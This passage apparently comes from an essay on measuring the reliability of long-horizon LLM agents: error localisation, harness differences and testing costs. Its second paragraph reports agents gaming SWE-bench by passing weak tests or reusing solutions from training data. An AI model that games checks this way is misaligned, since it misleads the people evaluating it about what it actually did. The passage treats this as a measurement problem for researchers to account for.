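The step where a run went wrong is also hard to find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which errors tended to start early and show symptoms late. An experimenter who recorded only symptoms would think the hazard rate rose during the task. Lim and colleagues used a model to find first errors, and about 91% of the steps it flagged matched human labels. That may be accurate enough to compare phone agents, but not to measure an error rate of one in 10,000.

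Cheating distorts the results in the other direction. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a widely used set of software bugs, came from weak tests or from solutions in the training data. An agent that passes this way hasn't done the steps, so its error rate looks too low. But counting every such run as a failure would confuse rule-breaking with unreliability, so researchers should report how often rule-breaking and ordinary failures each occur.

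Steps also differ between harnesses. In *SWE-Marathon*, the median run with GPT-5.5 used 0.4 million tokens in one harness and 4.8 million in another. An error rate per call from one harness therefore doesn't necessarily hold in another.

The cost depends mainly on the required reliability. At $0.11 per call, the 300,000 calls needed to show 99% reliability on a day's work would cost about $33,000. The 75 million needed for a year's work would cost about $8 million. Testers can run many chains at once, but a single chain covering a year's work would take nearly three months even if the agent worked around the clock, and developers might have replaced the model by then.
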